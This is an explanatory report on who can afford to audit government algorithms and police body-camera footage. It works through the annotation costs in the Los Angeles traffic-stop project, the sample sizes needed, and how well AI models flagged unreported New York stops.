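# Who can audit government algorithms and monitoring systems: the cost barrier facing citizens and civil society

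## What an audit is, and the argument that only a few can afford one

Governments increasingly use software to score, sort and track people, and they keep enormous stores of recordings of their own staff at work. A welfare department may use a statistical model to pick which benefit claims to review, and a police force may put a camera on every officer. A resident whose claim the model picks, or whom an officer stops in the street, might reasonably ask whether the department or the police treat people like them fairly, and whether they could check this for themselves.

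IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing an AI model to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to review. The department says that staff will make all the decisions. A month before that report, the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, meaning traits such as race or disability on which British law forbids discrimination (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, and gave no rates. The reply is compatible with the trial, because selecting a claim for review is a different step from referring it to a fraud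 investigator. But claimants cannot learn from it whether reviews fall more heavily on disabled people.

### Audits, complaints, disclosures and lawsuits

An audit systematically checks how a system or institution behaves against a stated standard and produces findings that others can use. The audited body is the agency or company whose system or conduct the auditor checks. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define the word more narrowly. They also require that the auditor be separate from the team that built the system and that the check serve accountability. They describe four stages, though not every audit goes through all of them. The auditor works out what harm to look for and who might suffer it, names the standard, measures the system against it, and takes the results to people who can act on them. The standard may be as vague as a list of AI principles or as exact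 as the four-fifths rule in American hiring, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the most-selected group.

An outside auditor is anyone who audits without holding a job or a contract with the audited body. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that "third-party audit" conventionally means an audit by someone engaged specifically to do it, usually to a preset standard, which excludes the journalists, academics and non-profits who exposed some of the best-known failures. The term "outside auditor" includes these groups, as any inquiry into what citizens can check must. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, describes a much-cited case in which the newsroom ProPublica analysed a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica showed that the score wrongly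 flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at a higher rate than white defendants.

A complaint concerns one case. A person tells the agency or an ombudsman what happened to them, and the best outcome is usually a remedy for that person. An auditor can use complaints to decide where to look, but even many complaints don't show how many other people had the same experience and didn't report it.

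In a disclosure, the audited body releases information about itself. If the Department for Work and Pensions had published the rates that Spencer wanted, that would have been a disclosure. An audit could have begun when somebody compared those rates with a standard or tested whether they were right.

In a lawsuit, a court rules on whether conduct is legal. In South Africa, a think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and a civil society movement, #PayTheGrants, sued over the automated vetting of applicants for a social grant that the government introduced in 2020. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case as of August 2026, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Unlike an auditor, a court can stop a system,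 and it can do so without anyone having counted the system's errors. A lawsuit and an audit can also be linked, with one leading to the other, as happened in New York.

### Algorithms that judge people, and institutions that record themselves

The welfare model and the reoffending score are algorithms that rate people. An auditor of such an algorithm typically compares the scores people in each group received with what later happened to them.

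Police footage calls for a different kind of audit, in which the auditor uses AI to examine the police as an institution. In 2013 a federal court found that the New York Police Department's stop-and-frisk practices violated the US Constitution. The court appointed an independent monitor, and its orders required officers to wear cameras. In 2021 it approved two studies of the footage. The current monitor, Mylan Denerstein, submitted one of them, by Rob Voigt and three colleagues, to the judge in *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026). The researchers used AI to analyse what officers say to people they stop. Lawyers had long used such footage as evidence in individual cases, but the study used it "as data", in the words of the team's own summary, *AI for Research*.

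One product can involve both kinds of audit. *Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (Graham, Alcocer and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies already sell police departments AI models that rate officers' compliance with policy from their footage. Such a model is itself an algorithm that judges people, so officers might want someone to audit it.

Both kinds of audit can require annotation, in which people label examples by hand, such as by marking whether a recording shows a search. With enough labels, an auditor can count cases or train a model to predict how a person would label a recording that nobody has watched. The New York team trained its models on encounters that retired judges and the monitor's staff had already classified.

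Compute is the processing power needed to store, transcribe or analyse records, and its price. Video uses a lot of it. *OmniEye* (2026), a system for analysing police footage, processes about a thousand images plus sound for every minute of recording, or some 60,000 images an hour. It runs on equipment ranging from a single graphics processor to a shared cluster with two.

### What accountability requires

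Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, once compared the word accountability to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, or a single person such as a minister or a journalist.

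The consequences only have to be possible, and they can be informal, such as bad publicity. They can also come from someone other than the forum. An audit office that exposes waste usually cannot order anyone to stop it, but parliament can put pressure on the minister, who can put pressure on the agency.

Under this definition, publishing records helps a forum but does not amount to accountability, because someone still has to examine the records and ask questions. In the exchange over Universal Credit, the actor was obliged to answer and the forum was entitled to ask, but the forum had no figure to check the answer against, which an audit could have supplied.

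Audit findings can also lead to no action. In the first half of 2025 the New York police department's own auditors judged 305 stops unlawful, and commanders took no action in 97 of those cases and rejected the finding in 29, according to Denerstein's *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* (2026). Bovens noted that public bodies may report to interest groups, charities and citizens' panels, but that such groups often cannot impose consequences, and he left open how far they count as full forums. A neighbourhood association that completed an audit would probably need to take its findings to a court, a council or a newspaper.

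### The argument in five premises

Put these pieces together with the cost of annotation and compute, and a pessimistic argument follows.

1. Some failures show only in bulk records, meaning records of many thousands of cases or more, such as a year of camera footage.
2. Finding those failures takes a great deal of data, annotation and compute.
3. Citizens and most civil society groups cannot pay for these, or cannot obtain them.
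4. Audit capacity (the access, money, skill and equipment that an audit takes) therefore rests with a few bodies, many of which depend on the body they audit.
5. Public accountability requires checks that are independent of the audited body.

The conclusion is that much government use of AI and data tools escapes public accountability.

New York's consent searches, in which an officer asks permission to search someone, show why people believe that some failures can be seen only across many cases. The law requires that the permission be voluntary, and the officer's words bear on whether it was. One officer who asks "you don't mind if I take a look?" may just have been careless that day, and a single video can't show that a whole department talks this way. Voigt and his colleagues analyzed transcripts of 1,770 encounters from 2023 in which officers had documented a request. The word "search"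 came up in 46.0% of them and "consent" in 12.7%. Automatic transcription misses words, but even by a cautious estimate that allows for this, at least three quarters of the encounters did not contain "consent". A missing word does not make a search unlawful, since courts weigh all the circumstances.

The same study found a racial gap that also can't be seen in any single case. New York law distinguishes a low-level encounter, in which the person is free to leave, from a stop, in which the police detain them. The team's models estimated from the language alone how likely each encounter was to be a stop. For low-level encounters, that estimated likelihood was 5 to 11 percentage points higher when the person was Black or Hispanic than when they were white or of another race, after the researchers controlled for factors such as the local crime rate. Paper records would have been a poor substitute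 for the footage. An earlier study for the same court found that officers had filed no stop report for about one in four of the people they stopped.

Someone then has to review the material. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totalling 12,212 hours. One person watching for eight hours every weekday would need about six years to get through them. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) cites the trial to argue that cameras do nothing for accountability unless someone reviews what they record. Benjamin Graham told LAist that most footage from Los Angeles goes into storage and nobody ever sees it (*A USC program uses AI to analyze LAPD traffic stops*). A model can do much of the watching, but only after people have labelled enough examples to train it. *The Subjectivity of Respect in Police Traffic Stops* (Golazizian, Rahmati and colleagues, 2026)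 reports that annotation took 18 months.

The Los Angeles researchers spent roughly $600,000 on annotators' wages alone. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, 2026) reports that the US Department of Justice awarded $836,000 for a project on body-camera recordings that ran from 2020 to 2024. Both projects were developing new methods as well as studying the police, so neither sum is the price of a routine check, but both are far more than a tenants' association could raise. Money alone may not be enough, because police departments usually own and control their footage, and *OmniEye* notes that many jurisdictions don't allow it to be transferred to outside computers. Birhane and colleagues observe that outside auditors in general struggle to get information and risk retaliation once they publish.

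If few people can pay for an audit and fewer can get access to the system, only the small group with both can do one. Graham and colleagues conclude from their own experience that an audit takes "a large, well-financed research team", and that the agency under study may keep "veto power" over what the team sees. They argue that social scientists should help build the tools, since otherwise people with less expertise or worse incentives will. Raji and colleagues, writing mostly about companies, found that laws and bills providing for outside checks admitted only a narrow set of auditors. The European Union's Digital Services Act gave access to academic researchers, while American proposals relied on understaffed regulators. Audits also involve a conflict of interest when the audited body chooses or pays the auditor.

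Much of the case for independence rests on comparisons like Denerstein's below, which covers four groups of reviewers in the first half of 2025.

| Reviewers of New York police encounters | Stops judged lawful | Frisks judged lawful | Searches judged lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' supervisors | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Command executives | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| The department's own auditors | 92% | 81% | 82% |
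| The court's monitor | 89% | 73% | 73% |

The department's auditors used to report much higher compliance rates than the monitor did, but the gap narrowed after the monitor's team worked with them.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, and evidence could overturn any of them. A small sample might expose a failure thought to require a year of footage, or a group with little money might finish an audit thought to require a university. Premise 5 is normative. The New York table is evidence about how reviewers behave, but it cannot establish what a government owes its citizens, or whether it is enough for a court monitor or an audit office to check on their behalf. Graham and his colleagues start from the view that citizens delegate authority to the state and that officials remain their agents. Someone can accept that and still disagree about who must do the checking. The word "many" in premise 4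 also matters, because if most of the few bodies able to audit were independent, the government would still have to answer to someone.

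## What one large audit cost: a thousand Los Angeles traffic stops

Benjamin Graham of the University of Southern California (USC) coordinates the Everyday Respect project, which studies how Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) officers talk to the drivers they pull over. The project's researchers paid their annotators roughly $600,000. That makes the second premise look plausible, since it suggests that some failures take a lot of money to find. Whether another auditor would have to spend as much depends on what the money paid for.

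### Getting into police headquarters

The university approached the police department, and the president of its oversight body, the Board of Police Commissioners, took up the idea. The agreement dates from December 2022. According to the slides that Graham later showed the commissioners, the Everyday Respect project's *Studying Officer-Driver Interactions Using Bodyworn Camera Footage & AI* (2025), it required the team to present an analysis of how officers' communication varied with the driver, the officer, the neighbourhood, and the nature and outcome of the stop.

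In *How LAPD is using artificial intelligence to study policing* (Wexler, 2023), Michel Moore, then the police chief, said that the department collected about 14,000 video clips a day and that the study was "not a gotcha". The department kept officers' identities from the researchers, and everyone on the project had to pass a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement. The team could therefore report how the department treats drivers, but not which officers treat them badly.

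Graham told the commissioners that the team wanted to describe patterns across many stops and would not judge whether an officer acted properly in any one of them. That is looser than most audits, but the team did measure conduct against standards. These included what residents said they expected from the police and the department's March 2022 policy on pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor violation as a reason to investigate something else.

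### From a survey to labels

To learn what residents expected, the team surveyed them in November 2023 and June 2024. It collected 2,058 usable responses and weighted them to match the city by age, race, education and income. In answer to open-ended questions, people described how they would and would not like an officer to speak and act during a stop. The team also interviewed residents, community organisations and police officers, read the department's training materials, and rode along with officers on patrol.

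Respondents of every race asked for respect and described it in similar terms, but Graham and colleagues found in the interviews that they wanted it for different reasons. Black and Latino drivers saw an officer's respect as a sign that the stop would probably stay peaceful. White drivers worried more about an expensive ticket. Some residents, especially non-white ones, also described being asked questions that implied they didn't belong in the neighbourhood, so the team had its annotators look for such questions. The finished list covered 73 things an officer might do and 46 things a driver might do.

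The department gave the team access to recordings of about 1,000 vehicle stops made between September 2021 and August 2022. The team used a stratified random sample, setting each group's share beforehand and drawing stops at random within the groups. It spread the stops across the months and chose stops with a search for half the sample. This provided enough searches to study, but raw percentages from the whole sample don't estimate rates for all LAPD stops, because presumably fewer than half of those involve a search.

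Several officers often record the same stop, so the sample came to about 1,800 recordings. Golazizian and colleagues report that these total 696.7 hours. The annotators labeled 899 stops. Some of the others were not vehicle stops, and for some the only footage came from an officer who had missed the main conversation.

Annotators worked through the recordings in phases. They first corrected the automatic transcripts, including mistakes about who was speaking. They then tagged the people and important objects on screen and noted each person's apparent race, gender and age. Other annotators recorded what officers and drivers did, what emotions they showed and how the stop ended. In the last phase, annotators rated each side's respect at 30-second intervals, gave an overall score from 1 to 5, and explained the score in their own words.

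All of this took place inside LAPD headquarters, because the department did not allow raw footage to leave the building. The team had to write its own annotation software to run there. Each annotator took a five-hour training course, which covered how to cope with distressing footage, and had weekly check-ins for the first few weeks.

### The bill

The annotators finished in August 2025 after about 13,000 hours of work, or nearly 19 hours of labour for each hour of footage.

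The published figures for their pay do not quite match. Graham and colleagues put the wages at roughly $600,000, while Golazizian and colleagues give hourly rates of $17.28 to $30, which comes to at most $390,000 for 13,000 hours. Paid training, meetings and payroll costs might explain some of the difference, but neither paper breaks down the total.

Wages were only part of the cost. Researchers spent thousands of hours of their own time designing the measures, writing the software, building models and dealing with the department and other interested groups. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures lists a grant of $1,059,829 to Graham and his colleague Nicholas Weller for 2024 and 2025. That grant also covers a study of police records from before and after the pretextual-stop policy, and it may have paid some of the annotators, so it can't simply be added to the $600,000. The National Science Foundation,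 Google, a Microsoft programme and USC also contributed. In 2025 the University of California, Riverside, announced another National Science Foundation grant to help build the AI models (UCR 2025).

The wages alone come to about $600 a stop. Graham told LAist that the department makes "give or take, a thousand stops a day", and Key says in *How researchers are learning what makes police stops feel respectful* that the team eventually wants to analyse roughly 30,000. At the same rate, the wages for labelling by hand would be about $600,000 for one day's stops and $18 million for all 30,000.

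| Stops | Annotators' wages at $600 a stop | Annotators' hours at 13 a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the sample) | $600,000 | 13,000 |
| 30,000 (the planned analysis) | $18 million | 390,000 |
| 365,000 (about one year) | $219 million | 4.7 million |

Labeling a full year of stops would take about 2,400 people working full time. Nobody has proposed this, and an auditor who only wants an average has no reason to do it. But an auditor looking for the worst stops in the city might want people to review every one, which would cost $219 million.

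This is why the team is training a model, which would make each further stop far cheaper to label. Graham and colleagues also cite privacy, because a model can search footage for patterns without another person watching the stop.

### Why the ratings were so expensive

For questions such as whether an officer was respectful, the team rejected the simplest way to label a recording, which is to have one trained person watch it and write down the answer. Graham and colleagues argue that reasonable people can disagree about such questions, and that researchers who settle on a single correct answer have tended to adopt the view of whoever holds power. A model trained only on police officers' judgements would learn to rate stops as police officers do.

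So the team deliberately hired people who were likely to disagree. It found former officers through the LAPD and a USC institute, and people with arrest records through organisations such as Homeboy Industries, which helps former gang members and people leaving prison. It trained people of similar backgrounds together in small groups, partly so that annotators with opposing views wouldn't persuade each other. It also paid for many of the recordings to be labelled by two or three people. By contrast, the New York monitor's researchers could train their models on existing classifications.

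The repeated labels allowed the team to test whether the choice of annotator mattered. For 295 recordings it had 813 sets of ratings on five subjective questions: how respectful the officer was, how respectful the driver was, how much danger each of them seemed to feel, and whether the stop was legitimate policing. The team split the variance of each rating, which measures how widely the scores spread, into a part that came from differences between videos, a part that came from differences between annotators, and a remainder. The annotators' share is then

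annotator variance ÷ (video variance + annotator variance + remaining variance).

If everyone used the scale in the same way, the choice of annotator would explain almost none of the spread in ratings. For the subjective questions it explained a substantial share, and for some of them it explained as much as the choice of video, or more. Annotators differed little in a similar test on two factual questions, whether officers searched anyone and whether they found contraband. That test used 2,088 annotations of another 903 videos.

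This affects the price of other audits. Someone who wants to know whether officers searched the driver can probably rely on one careful annotator of any background. The same may be true of whether an officer explained the reason for the stop, which Graham told the commissioners is also relatively easy for AI models to detect. Much of the work in Los Angeles went into harder questions. In a smaller check with more modest aims, the LAPD's inspector general reviewed 300 traffic stops from 2023 and found violations in searches, camera use and documentation, according to LAist's *What LAPD requires during stops — and where its gang unit fell short* (2026).

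It's less clear that the expensive design captured what the team hoped it would. Golazizian and colleagues found that annotators' experience of the justice system predicted their scores for respect, while age, race and gender did not. Compared with annotators who had neither a police background nor an arrest record, those with arrest records scored officers 0.55 points higher on the five-point scale, and those with police backgrounds 0.53 points higher. The result for annotators with arrest records is the opposite of what most people would guess, but it could just reflect the habits of two people. Only 27 annotators gave these ratings, of whom five had police backgrounds and two had arrest records. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that capturing the range of views in a city would probably take hundreds of annotators.

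Hiring more annotators would not remove a prejudice that most of them share. With other factors held constant, annotators scored officers they perceived as having a foreign accent 1.36 points lower for respect. Those officers may have been ruder, or annotators may have heard the accent itself as rudeness. The team's method preserves disagreement between annotators, but a bias common to nearly all of them would produce agreement, and a model would learn it.

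### What the audit found

Graham presented the first results from the footage to the commissioners on 16 December 2025. They came from the human labels alone.

In stops without a search, officers showed more respect to Black drivers than to Hispanic drivers, and more respect to drivers who looked wealthier, but the team found no significant difference between white and non-white drivers. In stops with a search, it found no significant differences by race or wealth, though officers and drivers were both less respectful. Officers insulted or verbally attacked drivers in only 26 of 895 stops, and drivers did the same to officers in only 52 of 890. Both were more common in stops with a search, and neither varied with the driver's race.

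The findings of "no difference" deserve some caution. The comparison of respect by race included 66 white, 86 Black and 218 Hispanic drivers in stops without a search, but only 17 white drivers in stops with one. With so few, the team could easily have missed a real gap, so a group that wanted to know whether officers treat white drivers better during searches would learn little from this audit, despite its cost. The comparison by wealth has the same weakness, since annotators judged only 15 drivers in the stops without a search to be wealthy.

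The most recent stop in the sample took place more than three years before the presentation, so finding out whether officers still behaved the same way would have required newer footage. A police captain told the commission that the department looked forward to using the research to bring about "actionable change", but the department did not respond to LAist's request for comment on the findings.

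### The model, and what has happened to it

Golazizian and colleagues describe one model the team has built so far, based on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model that anyone can download. They gave it the transcript of a stop and a description of an annotator, including age, race, gender and experience of the justice system. The model had to predict the annotator's score and the reasons for it. They used 80% of the conversations for training, 10% for choosing the best version and 10% for the final test. In a further round of training, they showed the model pairs of explanations and taught it to prefer the one closer to what the annotator had written.

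After the first round, the model's predictions of officers' scores on a five-point scale were off by an average of 0.35 points for annotators with arrest records, 0.74 for those with police backgrounds and 0.57 for those with neither. The further round improved the explanations slightly but left the overall error in the scores about the same. Guessing 4 every time would also have produced fairly small errors, because the average score for officers in the wider set of ratings was 4.00 and most scores were near it. The model did best on the group with two members, whose habits may have been easier to learn.

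This model uses only transcripts, so it cannot distinguish a sarcastic "have a nice day" from a sincere one. The team plans to add sound and video, which may not be easy. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in a quarter of cases, AI models could not identify basic details such as whether an officer had handcuffed someone or drawn a gun.

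After the December presentation, Graham told LAist that the team would improve its model over the winter and spring, use it on more LAPD footage, present the new findings to the commissioners and then release the model to the public. Any police department could use it for free, and anyone could see how it worked. In July 2026 the Everyday Respect project's website still described the analysis of 30,000 stops and the release of the tools as plans. Moore had predicted in September 2023 that a final report would take 18 to 24 months. The department has not said whether it will use the model. Graham said that police in Rochester, New York, might work with the team on a trial of de-escalation techniques.

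### What outsiders can reuse

The Everyday Respect project has already published its annotation software as open source and posted its training materials online. Graham and colleagues have also posted the annotation manual, their analysis code, and the survey responses and annotation data with identifying details removed. A local group that had footage from its own police department could use the same questions and software without paying to develop them. A statistician with no connection to the police could recalculate the results, or reweight the sample to estimate how often something happens across all stops.

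The agreement with the city keeps the recordings from the public, and the team releases no raw video, audio or unredacted transcripts. People outside the project therefore have to trust the labels. They can't check whether an annotator missed a search, apply a stricter definition of respect to the same stops, or compare the video with what the officer wrote afterwards. The people in the videos have a strong interest in these restrictions, since many of them were filmed at a distressing time and never agreed to take part in research.

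Releasing the model would not solve this, because a tenants' association could download it for free but would still have no recordings to run it on. Police departments would save the most money, since they already have the footage.

Graham and colleagues write that an academic working alone would struggle to start such a project, and that another team might not get the same access even with enough money. Their own access depended on a commission that wanted the study and a chief willing to risk embarrassment. Graham told the commissioners that community organisations, as well as city officials, could ask his team for further analyses. A neighbourhood group could therefore get answers from the footage through the team, if the team had time and the question fell within its agreement with the city.

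## How much data an audit needs

The Los Angeles team worked with about 700 hours of footage, which is very little compared with police archives. Axon, the largest American supplier of police cameras, also stores the recordings. ProPublica's *Police Turn to AI to Review Bodycam Footage* reports that Axon's database grew from around six terabytes in 2016 to more than 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) by early 2024, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video. No tenants' association could store or watch that much footage.

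An audit probably wouldn't need all the data a monitoring system collects. Data is one of the costs of an audit, and video files are enormous, but the strength of the findings depends mostly on how many cases the auditor checks and how the auditor picks them.

### The size of the footage

ProPublica's comparison of 100 petabytes to 5,000 years of video implies about 2.3 gigabytes an hour, since 100 petabytes is 100 million gigabytes and 5,000 years is about 43.8 million hours. At that rate, the 700 hours from Los Angeles would take up about 1.6 terabytes and fit on a portable hard drive.

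Transcripts are far smaller than the video. The New York AI study, which Denerstein (2026) submitted to the court, cites research in which officers' first 45 words took roughly 27 seconds. At that pace, 700 hours contain about 4.2 million words, or 25 megabytes of plain text. With drivers' words and speaker labels, the total would still be tens of megabytes, about the size of a minute or two of the video.

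New York officers made about 4.7 million recordings of investigative encounters in 2023. If these averaged 14 minutes, like the 1.3 million California videos analysed by a team that also studied New York encounters, they would total about 1.1 million hours. The video would fill 2.5 petabytes, but the transcripts would fill about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Transcripts leave out tone of voice and anything that happens in silence, and someone has to produce them from the video. Still, the team had no direct access to the New York video or audio files and worked from transcripts.

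### How many cases

Suppose an auditor wants to know how common a failure is. The auditor draws n cases at random, checks each one and reports the share that failed. The number needed is

n = z²p(1−p)/d²

Here p is a rough guess at the failure rate, d is the margin of error the auditor will accept, and z depends on how confident the auditor wants to be (1.96 for the usual 95% confidence). To estimate a failure rate of about 3% to within 1 percentage point, the auditor needs 1.96² × 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 0.01², or about 1,100 cases. An auditor who accepts a margin of 5 points needs at most 385 cases, whatever the failure rate.

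The formula omits the size of the archive, which has only a slight effect. For an archive of N cases, the exact requirement is n ÷ (1 + (n−1)/N). In the 3% example, that gives 1,006 cases for an archive of 10,000, 1,112 for 200,000 and 1,118 for 5 million. A randomly drawn case is about as informative from a small archive as from a huge one, so a city that films ten times as much doesn't need an audit ten times as large.

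Twelve retired New York State judges reviewed officers' recordings in a study run by Kathleen Doherty and Annie Chen of the City University of New York. Denerstein (2025) filed their report with the court. Between 16 March and 15 May 2022, officers made 1,542,471 recordings, which included about 200,000 encounters they had treated as low-level. The researchers drew 1,000 of these encounters at random and discarded those that fell outside the study or had incomplete footage, which left 622. Two judges watched each one, and a third joined if they disagreed.

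The judges found that 19 of the 622 encounters, or 3%, contained a stop that officers had not reported. The researchers put the true rate between 1.8% and 4.5%. The formula gives almost the same margin for a sample of 622, about 1.4 points either way, even though the judges had looked at only 0.3% of the low-level encounters. But because some cases were discarded, an auditor who wanted 1,100 usable encounters would have had to draw about 1,800.

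Three per cent of 200,000 is 6,000 unreported stops in two months, with a range of 3,600 to 9,000. The researchers warned against precise projections, partly because the discarded encounters might have had a different rate. But even the low estimate exceeds the 3,398 encounters that officers labelled or reported as pedestrian stops in the same period.

The judges also reviewed 1,453 of those acknowledged stop encounters and found 72% of the stops constitutional and 19% unconstitutional, with no verdict on the rest. Stops that officers began on their own initiative were unconstitutional 46% of the time, compared with 11% for stops made in response to a call or a witness. A couple of dozen stops of each kind would be enough to show a difference that large. Of 1,178 reported stops, supervisors found that 11 lacked reasonable suspicion, while the judges found that 117 did. Less than a year of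 footage would have been enough to show that supervisors were missing most of these stops.

### Comparing groups

Smaller differences take more cases. To compare two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the auditor needs, in each group,

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the gap is real, an audit of this size will detect it four times out of five. To tell a 3% rate from a 5% rate, the auditor needs about 1,500 cases per group. Both formulas assume the cases are independent. If many of them involve the same few officers, the auditor needs more cases.

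The judges' review had this problem when the researchers looked at race. Only 167 of the people in their analysis were neither Black nor Hispanic, and police had mostly stopped them in different circumstances from the others. After the researchers weighted the data to compare similar stops, those 167 people provided about as much information as 50 would have. The study could reliably have detected a gap only if Black people experienced unconstitutional actions at least twice as often. In one version of the analysis, leaving out eight people whose race was unclear made a difference statistically significant. The researchers called the results inconclusive.

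A larger random sample would have helped, but only about 11% of the people in the sample were neither Black nor Hispanic, so a random sample with 1,500 of them would include about 13,600 people. Officers reported nearly 17,000 stops in all of 2023. If the records listed race, an auditor could sample the smaller group directly, but would still need most of a year's cases from that group.

### Using a model to find failures

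Sometimes the auditor needs to find individual failures, for instance to discipline or retrain officers. Finding 200 failures takes about 6,700 random reviews at a 3% failure rate and 200,000 at a rate of one in a thousand.

Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, tried to shorten the search. They note in an essay for Vital City that even a very determined monitor can review only a couple of thousand of New York's nearly five million recordings a year. So they trained models on 2,858 encounters that experts had already judged. The retired judges' review supplied 1,702 of these, and the monitor's audits of recordings that officers had labelled "Level 2" supplied the other 1,156. Level 2 encounters are low-level encounters in which police may ask accusatory questions.

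The team tested each model on encounters that were not in its training data and balanced the tests so that guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model had to tell apart | Who had judged the encounters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops and low-level encounters that officers had recorded correctly | Retired judges | 91.0% |
| Unreported stops and true low-level encounters | Monitor's team | 72.9% |
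| Stops and low-level encounters in all the data | Both | 81.7% |
| Unconstitutional and constitutional stops | Retired judges | 71.6% |

The 91.0% figure is the least useful of these numbers to an auditor because it comes from encounters where the paperwork was already correct. Models did much worse at spotting stops that officers had concealed or mislabelled.

These figures may understate what is possible. The automatic transcripts had errors in about 31 of every 100 words and often confused who was speaking. On transcripts that people had corrected, accuracy in telling stops from low-level encounters rose from 81.2% to 87.6%. The team also sent no data to outside AI services, so it used only fairly simple models that could run on its own computers. A method that counts words and short phrases did about as well as the two small language models the team tried.

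To see what this would mean for an audit, the team ranked the monitor's 1,156 recordings by how likely each was to be a stop. The monitor's staff had found 216 unreported stops among them, or 18.7%. The top 300 recordings, about a quarter of the total, contained 109 of these stops, a hit rate of 36.3%. A reviewer working in random order would have needed about 580 recordings to find 109 stops, so the model roughly halved the work. The study describes the result as finding half the stops with a quarter of the effort, which makes the saving sound larger.

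The team's projection for the whole city looks too optimistic. The team estimates that almost all of the top 3% of low-level recordings would be unreported stops, or 5,490 a month, because the seven highest-ranked recordings were all unreported stops. But those seven were 3% of the unreported stops and only 0.6% of the recordings, so the same reasoning supports about 1,100 a month.

The hit rate also depends on how common unreported stops are in the recordings searched. The judges found them in 18.7% of the recordings in this test, but in only 3% of low-level encounters overall. If the model distinguished them from other encounters equally well across the city, only about 7% of recordings scoring as high as the top 300 would be unreported stops, which is still more than twice the rate from searching at random. The team argues that hit rates could be higher than in its test because a bigger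 archive contains more extreme cases to pick from, but it has not yet tried the model on the full archive.

### What the larger dataset added

The AI study found racial gaps where the judges' review had been inconclusive. Besides the gap in low-level encounters, the team found one in unreported stops. After the team controlled for gender, borough and local crime, the model's estimated probability of a constitutional violation in those stops was 22 percentage points higher for Black people and 17 points higher for Hispanic people than for everyone else. The differences in reported stops were not significant after the same controls.

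The models might have learned only to associate stops with the way Black New Yorkers speak, so the team retrained them using only encounters with Black civilians. The gaps in unreported stops shrank to 15 and 12.5 points. This is good evidence that the language differs, but weaker evidence about how often officers break the law, because the model scored words while the judges decided whether a stop was constitutional.

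For consent searches, the team matched footage to 1,770 of the 2,005 requests that officers documented in 2023. A random sample of 100 would have been enough to show that the word "consent" was rare, since it would have given the word's frequency to within about 7 percentage points.

Other findings did need the full year of data. Officers asked to "check" someone or something in 36.7% of the encounters, and asked whether the person would "mind" in 16.8%. The second phrasing is confusing because "yes" can mean "yes, I mind" or "yes, go ahead". After controlling for other factors, officers used it about 5 percentage points more often with Black people than with others. An auditor would need roughly 800 encounters per group to detect a gap of that size.

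In 2.7% of the encounters, or about 48, the transcript contained a phrase such as "I don't consent". Officers recorded consent in 51% of those. A sample of 100 would have included about three such encounters, too few to reveal a pattern.

### Random and targeted audits

An auditor can check cases drawn by chance (a random audit) or the cases that a model ranks as most likely to contain a failure (a targeted audit). A targeted audit finds more failures per hour, but it can't by itself show how common they are. If the monitor had reviewed only the 300 top-ranked recordings and treated the result as the department's failure rate, it would have reported 36.3%, almost double the true rate for the full set of recordings.

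The hit rate from a targeted audit would also be a poor guide to progress, because a lower rate the next year might mean that officers had improved or that they had learned to avoid the phrases the model flags. A targeted audit also misses stops that the model ranks low. Half of the unreported stops fell outside the top 300, and the team suspects that some of these counted as stops because of things a transcript can't capture, such as several officers surrounding a person.

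Combining the two methods avoids much of this. Suppose the monitor's staff had reviewed the top 300 recordings and a random 100 of the other 856. They would have found 109 unreported stops in the top 300 and, on average, 12 or 13 in the random 100. Each recording in the random 100 represents 8.56 recordings, so they would have estimated about 107 stops in the other 856, for a total near the true 216. An entirely random audit of 400 recordings would have estimated the rate more precisely, to within about 3 percentage points instead of 4.5, but it would have found only about 75 of the stops instead of about 120.

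The monitor already has to weight data this way. According to NYPD Monitor, the monitor's website for reports, a recent audit took a fixed number of videos from each category of encounter. Since some categories are far more common than others, the auditor has to weight each one by its real size before estimating a citywide rate. Lau (2026), in *NYPD is underreporting stop-and-frisks, says monitor*, puts the number of unreported stops in 2025 at almost 10,000.

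Voigt and his colleagues say it is hard to determine, for a whole department, how often stops go unreported and whether compliance is improving. Random audits can answer both questions if the changes are fairly large. The monitor found that officers had failed to document 41% of stops in 2024, 31% in the first quarter of 2025 and 27% in the second. It audits about 225 recordings of stops each quarter, which gives a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points. The fall from 31% to 27% could therefore be chance, while the fall from 41% is harder to attribute to chance. A larger sample would show whether the smaller fall was real, and would still be a tiny share of the archive.

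### Questions that need bulk records

Some audit questions do require a lot of data, including those about rare failures. If an auditor checks 600 cases and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%. Among 200,000 encounters, that would be 1,000 people. To find very rare but serious failures, the auditor needs either many records or a good way to rank them. Small groups are difficult to audit for a similar reason, since a sample that describes the whole city well may include only a few of their members.

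Individual officers are even harder to audit. A random sample of 1,100 encounters from a department as large as New York's would include most officers once or not at all. Even 200 recordings of one officer would leave a margin of error of more than 2 percentage points around a 3% failure rate, so an auditor could easily conclude that an officer performs badly when the result was due to chance.

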